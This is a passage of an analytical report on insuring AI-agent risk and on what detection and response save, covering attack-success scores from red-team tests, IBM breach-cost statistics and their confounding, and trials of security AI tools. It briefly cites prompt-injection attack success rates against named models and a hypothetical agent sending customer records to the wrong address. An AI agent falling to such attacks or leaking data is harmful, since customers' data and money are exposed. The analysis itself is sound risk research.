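Models are replaced so quickly that there is a strong argument against relying on old losses, but test scores also go out of date for the same reason. Fable 5.1 was current for only ten weeks, from 1 September until Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on 9 November. A score from the start of a one-year policy might describe a model that the customer stops using within months, so the insurer would have to test again after each major change.

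In the coding tests with probes on, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 about a fifth as often as against Fable 5.1 when Gray Swan used the original attacker, but 1.4 times as often when it used the stronger one. An insurer that set premiums in proportion to these rates would therefore charge Opus 5 customers much less or considerably more than Fable 5.1 customers, depending on the attacker used. Customers and developers would also have reason to favour the test that made them look safest, and to prepare for its scenarios.

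Scores also cover only the middle term of the formula, the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose one company's agent faces 100 attacks a year, of which 2 per cent succeed, and 5 per cent of the successful attacks cause harm. Another company's agent faces 2,000 attacks, of which 0.5 per cent succeed, and 10 per cent of those cause harm. The first agent's attack success rate is four times as high, but its expected number of incidents is a tenth as large, at 0.1 a year against 1. Trout and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that insurers also adjust prices for the system's specifications and safeguards, and work with model developers to track how much each customer uses AI.

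To decide how much money to hold in reserve, an insurer needs to know how closely its customers' risks are linked, as well as how large each risk is. If 1,000 customers each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim and the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If the customers all share one weakness, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. Many customers could share a weakness because, according to the same report, three developers supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments.

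Insurers need data on losses to test whether scores predict them, and Resilience's lack of losses from prompt injection suggests that there are still very few. Such a test is possible, since patching speed, another technical measurement, predicts claims in ordinary cyber insurance.

To repeat this for AI, an insurer would record each customer's score when the policy began, along with the number of agents and what those agents could access, and then check whether customers with better scores made fewer claims. Detecting a halving of the risk would take about 70 incidents. If one customer in 1,000 made a relevant claim each year, the insurer would need to follow about 70,000 customers for a year. Coalition has enough customers to do this alone, and several smaller insurers could pool their records, which Trout and colleagues also recommend. Until then, an insurer could reasonably use a poor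 score as a reason to inspect a customer's system or require another safeguard, but it has little basis for deciding how large a discount to give for a good score.

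## Detection, response and the cost of incidents

Access limits and filters will not stop every incident, so companies also pay for tools and procedures that find incidents sooner and limit the damage. The best-known estimate of the savings is IBM's $1.93 million per breach, which compares organisations that use AI and automation extensively for security with those that use none. The estimate covers data breaches of every kind and measures the savings from using AI for defence, not from controls on AI systems.

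### How a faster response could save money

A faster response lowers only the costs that grow while an incident continues. Suppose an AI agent starts sending customer records to the wrong address, at 100 an hour. If the company stops it after two hours instead of two days, it has to warn and help 200 customers rather than 4,800, which saves $46,000 at $10 each. Finding out why the agent did it costs about the same either way.

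| Measure | Costs it could lower | Costs it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | Notification and post-breach response, if fewer records leak; lost business, if systems are down for less time | Detection and escalation, if staff investigate more alerts |
| Logging | Detection and escalation, because investigators have less to reconstruct; notification, if the log shows who was unaffected | Storage, and the harm done if someone steals the logs |
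| Rehearsed response plan | Crisis management, legal work and downtime | Staff time for the exercises |
| Ability to stop an agent | Notification and post-breach response; also stolen money and harm to outsiders, which IBM leaves out | Lost business, if other work depends on the agent |

Logging matters more for AI agents than for most software, because the same agent may do different things each time it runs. A company with 50,000 customers does not have to warn all of them if it can show which 200 customers' records left its systems. EMA's survey found that companies' records of agent activity were patchy, which suggests that many could not show this.

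Stopping an agent usually means revoking its credentials. This works only if the company knows every credential the agent holds and every other agent it has started. Gravitee's November survey suggests that companies often revoke access during live incidents, but it doesn't show how much money this saves them.

Two cases from 2026 show that a longer incident does not always cause more harm. The false tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days but did almost no harm. At Binance, the unauthorised transfers lasted just under four hours and came to $6.3 billion. If the attacker moved the money at an even pace, cutting off access an hour sooner would have saved about $1.6 billion, or less if the largest transfers came first.

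### The $1.93 million difference

IBM describes the $1.93 million as an average saving from AI and automation. ComplexDiscovery calls it a correlation and notes that the study does not account for the maturity of each organisation's security programme. Organisations with mature programmes may both buy these tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons.

The two latest editions give similar differences in cost but not in time.

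| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive use | $3.62 million, 204 days | $4.00 million, 215 days |
| No use | $5.52 million, 284 days | $5.93 million, 280 days |
| Difference | $1.90 million, 80 days | $1.93 million, 65 days |

Extensive users' cost saving grew slightly in 2026, although their lead in speed fell by 19 per cent. IBM had written in 2025 that the quicker speeds "directly equated to cost savings", which implies that the saving should have shrunk. For speed to explain the 2026 saving, each day saved would have to be worth 25 per cent more than a year earlier, but the average breach cost rose by only 12 per cent.

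The comparison also leaves out organisations that made limited use of the tools. Extensive users made up 36 per cent of the 2026 sample, and their breaches cost $990,000 less than the overall average, about half the headline saving. The published 2025 figures imply that breaches at the 40 per cent of organisations with limited use cost about $4.3 million on average, so costs fell steadily as use rose. This could be because the tools work, or because better-run organisations tend to buy more of them.

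Differences between countries are unlikely to explain the whole $1.93 million gap between non-users and extensive users of AI. American breaches averaged $11.5 million, and if American organisations made up 11 per cent of the sample, as in 2025, the others averaged about $4.2 million. To produce the whole gap, the American share would have to be 26 percentage points higher among non-users than among extensive users, which would require American companies to be unusually slow to automate. IBM's (2026) Canadian press release also reports that within Canada, where breaches averaged CA$7.11 million, extensive use of AI was associated with costs about CA$3.41 million lower. Country cannot explain that difference, but its size is uncertain because Canada supplied only about 30 organisations in 2025.

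Sector does not explain the difference in costs much better. Breaches at financial firms averaged $6.29 million, and those at other organisations averaged about $4.8 million if finance again made up 14 per cent of the sample. Even if every non-user were a financial firm and no extensive user were, the two groups would differ by only $1.5 million. Large organisations and banks probably automate more and have more expensive breaches, which would make any benefit of automation look smaller.

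The size of the breach could matter more. IBM puts the cost of each lost customer record at $192, so a breach with 10,000 fewer records would cost about $1.9 million less. That saving is part of the benefit if extensive users lost fewer records because they caught intruders sooner, but not if they kept less data in any one place.

The strongest alternative explanation for the lower breach costs among extensive users of the tools is that they have better security teams. IBM does not publish security budgets, but its 2025 edition reports that breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organisations with a severe shortage of security skills, against $3.65 million at those with little or no shortage. If 80 per cent of extensive users and 30 per cent of non-users had enough skilled staff, this alone would produce a difference of about $785,000, or 40 per cent of the $1.90 million gap between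 the two groups that year, even if the tools had no effect. Smaller differences in breach size, budget or data storage could account for much of the rest.

Another bias may make the comparison understate what the tools save. If automation stops the easy breaches altogether, those that remain at organisations that use it extensively will be harder and more expensive. IBM could narrow the range by comparing extensive users with non-users among organisations with enough skilled staff.

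It is also unclear which tools would account for any benefit, since "AI and automation" covers everything from simple scripts to autonomous agents. IBM writes that half of the breached organisations had deployed AI agents in threat hunting, response and containment. According to Kiteworks, half had agents somewhere in their security operations, and of those, 56 per cent used them for threat hunting and 54 per cent for automated response. Those shares would be only 28 and 27 per cent of all the organisations studied.

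### Why the smaller factors do not add up

IBM also lists factors associated with lower breach costs. In 2026, DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development, was associated with the largest reduction, at $253,805. Identity and access management followed at $225,622, and the figure for encryption was $213,478. ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM published only 20 of the 30 factors it analysed.

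The three amounts probably overlap, like those in the 2025 edition, so the combined saving is probably less than their sum of $693,000. For example, suppose half of all organisations have all three controls and breaches that cost $4.8 million, while the other half have none and breaches that cost $5.2 million. Each control is then associated with a cost $200,000 below the $5 million average. These differences add up to $600,000, but organisations with all three controls are only $200,000 below the average.

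The savings from each control could not be added together even if each were a true effect, because two controls can prevent the same loss. If encryption makes stolen records unreadable, so the company does not have to notify anyone, better login checks cannot save the notification cost again.

The $1.93 million for AI and automation is not directly comparable with the smaller amounts, including the one for DevSecOps. It is the difference between the two extremes, whereas the smaller amounts are differences from an average that already includes organisations with the control. Comparing them directly makes AI and automation appear to be worth nearly eight times as much as DevSecOps. In 2025, IBM published both kinds of figure for DevSecOps. The difference from the average was $227,192, and the difference between organisations that used it heavily and those that used it little or not at all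 was $1.13 million. The AI figure was 1.7 times the second amount, which is measured on a more similar basis.

When IBM assessed security tools that use generative AI as a separate factor that year, they were associated with costs $162,574 below the average. Employee training was associated with costs $192,266 below it. The chart containing these amounts gives the average as $4.88 million, which was the previous year's figure. The label may just be out of date, but if IBM used the wrong average in the calculation, all the amounts are wrong.

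### Breaches shorter and longer than 200 days

A breach shorter than 200 days cost $4.32 million, compared with $5.65 million for a longer one. SecureWorld attributed this gap almost entirely to response speed, and Baker Donelson likewise treats it as a reason to invest in detection, automated response and exercises.

IBM's averages could arise even if shortening a breach saved no money. Suppose simple breaches cost $4 million and complex ones $6 million, however long they last. If complex breaches made up 16 per cent of the short ones and 83 per cent of the long ones, the averages would almost exactly match IBM's. Hiring faster investigators would then shorten complex breaches without reducing their cost.

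The 200-day figures also limit how much of the $1.93 million difference between extensive users and non-users could come from faster response. The two average costs combine to $4.99 million only if about half of the breaches lasted more than 200 days. The overall average was 247 days and the shorter breaches averaged at most 200, so the longer ones must have averaged at least 293. The $1.33 million difference in cost is therefore spread over at least 93 days, or at most $14,300 a day. At that rate, responding 65 days faster would save no more than about $930,000, less than half of the $1.93 million. This estimate assumes that each extra day costs about the same and that duration caused the entire difference in cost, which tends to overstate the savings.

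IBM's comparison of breaches by who discovered them has a similar problem. In 2025, breaches found by an organisation's own security team cost $4.18 million, while those revealed by the attacker cost $5.08 million. Attackers often reveal themselves to demand a ransom, so the comparison partly measures the difference in cost between extortion and other breaches.

The share of breaches that internal teams found fell from 50 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, even though extensive use of AI and automation rose from 32 to 36 per cent. The samples differ, but the two editions give no sign that wider automation helped the organisations studied find more of their own breaches.

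### Do rehearsals prevent breaches?

In Marsh McLennan's 2025 study, organisations that rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a material cyber event. This is odd, because a rehearsal prepares staff for what happens after an intruder gets in and should not make an intrusion less likely.

The most likely explanation is that rehearsals are a sign of a well-run organisation. A company whose executives rehearse for a breach probably also patches promptly and checks its backups. Marsh's head of cyber insurance says that planning encourages "positive security behaviors and strong control implementations", but good management could equally be responsible for both the planning and the behaviour. The E-value for a 13 per cent reduction is only about 1.6, so a weak confounder would be enough to explain it.

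Rehearsals could still have some effect. Help Net Security reports that the study's planning category included red-team tests, in which testers try to break in. A company can fix the holes they find before a criminal uses them. A practised team might also contain an intrusion before it becomes serious enough for an insurance claim, which would reduce the number of material events without reducing the number of break-ins.

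Marsh's result does not show whether rehearsing makes a breach cheaper, which is the main reason to rehearse. IBM's data don't show this either, because none of the 30 factors in its 2025 edition is a tested response plan. An insurer or broker with claims records could find out by comparing the size of claims from clients that rehearse with those from clients that don't but have otherwise similar controls.

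### Experiments with security teams

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when well-run organisations choose better tools. Microsoft has run several on its own products. The first, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), asked outside participants to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and choose a response. Both novices and professionals were faster and more accurate with the AI assistant. Microsoft tested 147 security professionals, according to its *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*. They worked in a system that Microsoft had built for the experiment, so the trial could not measure the cost of a real breach.

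A later trial shows more clearly where the time savings come from. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. A second group saw the emails in the same order but wasn't told about the agent, and a third worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono altered some of its verdicts to see how analysts would handle errors.

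Bono then calculated what would happen if analysts checked only the emails that the agent flagged, as they do with the real product.

| | No agent | Agent with no errors | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time, relative to no agent | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Share of malicious emails found | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Share of emails judged malicious that really were | 42% | 100% | 88% |

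Most of the gain came from analysts leaving emails unread. When analysts with the agent went through all 25 emails, they took about 50 minutes, compared with 57 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent also made analysts less careful about emails it had wrongly cleared. Those who saw its verdicts missed 46 per cent of these emails, compared with 17 per cent for those without the agent.

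The trial did not measure costs, but its timings allow a rough estimate. At a company where staff report 1,000 emails a week, checking them all would take about 38 hours. Checking only the malicious ones, about 118, would take five or six. At $60 an hour, the company would save about $100,000 a year, before paying for the agent. If one missed email led to a breach of average cost by IBM's measure, the loss would cancel about 50 years of savings. The agent's effect on total cost therefore depends mainly on the emails it misses. Analysts found fewer malicious emails with the less accurate agent (70 per cent instead of 79), but the trial was too small to tell whether the drop was real.

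How an AI tool gives guidance can matter as much as whether it gives any. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a small experiment with an AI tool for investigating alerts. People judged 86.5 per cent of alerts correctly when the tool gave its guidance once, compared with 65.4 per cent without it, and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. An iterative version of the tool did not improve accuracy and barely improved speed. The experiment appears to have had only 13 participants, a number inferred from the percentages.

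### Evidence from working teams

Studies of real security work have weaker designs but more realistic conditions. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) linked the adoption of generative AI to improvements in four measures, including how often teams had to reopen an incident and how long they took to classify an alert about a possible data leak. They acknowledge that unobserved confounders prevent them from showing that adoption caused the improvements. Reopening an incident takes staff time, but none of the four measures is a monetary cost.

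Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI companion that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report. They estimate that the companion saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of the time they spent on each ticket. This estimate relies on the analysts' recollection of how long the work took by hand, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets studied. Use was voluntary, so analysts may also have chosen the tickets where the companion helped most.

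The same study suggests why an automated response could be disruptive. Analysts kept at least part of the companion's text in 91 per cent of tickets, but in 34 of the 108 tickets they deleted the action it recommended, in two cases because someone had already taken it. Fifteen of the alerts it could not decide on came from one harmless pattern, which analysts recognised because students at the university often set up such connections. If the companion had been able to act alone, it might have disabled accounts or blocked traffic needlessly. The researchers gave it read-only access, so a mistaken investigation wasted only time.

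*Diviner* (2026), a large study of technical failures rather than security incidents, describes an AI agent that helps engineers find the cause of faults in large computer systems. Incidents where engineers used the agent took 52 per cent less time to bring under control, but required only 15 per cent less work before that point. If security incidents followed the same pattern, a faster response would reduce lost business much more than the bill for investigators. In a simpler comparison, the median time was about 67 per cent lower with the agent. Neither comparison was randomised, and engineers may have used the agent on easier faults.

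### Measuring money instead of minutes

Measuring time is more practical than measuring cost because times vary less, so a trial needs fewer cases. In *ContextBuddy*, the standard deviation of the time per alert, a measure of how widely the times varied, was about two-thirds of the average. With that much variation, a trial needs about 160 cases in each group to detect a 20 per cent reduction reliably. Incident costs vary far more because a few incidents are extremely expensive. If their standard deviation is twice the average, the same trial needs nearly 1,600 incidents in each group. The two groups together would be more than five times the size of IBM's whole sample.

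A vendor with many customers could measure how a new detection or response feature affects incident costs by switching it on for customers in random order. It would have to grade each incident's severity from what was known at the first alert, since a fast response can make a serious incident look minor afterwards. It would also need to know what each incident actually cost the customer, including incidents that cost nothing. For AI agents, the records should include when the agent first went wrong, when someone noticed and when its access ended, so that researchers could separate the benefit of noticing sooner from the benefit of being able to stop the agent.

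An insurer is better placed to gather the bills because it already pays many of them. Coalition's roughly 1,540 claims a year would supply enough cases in about two years if it offered the feature to a random half of its policyholders and most of that half turned it on.
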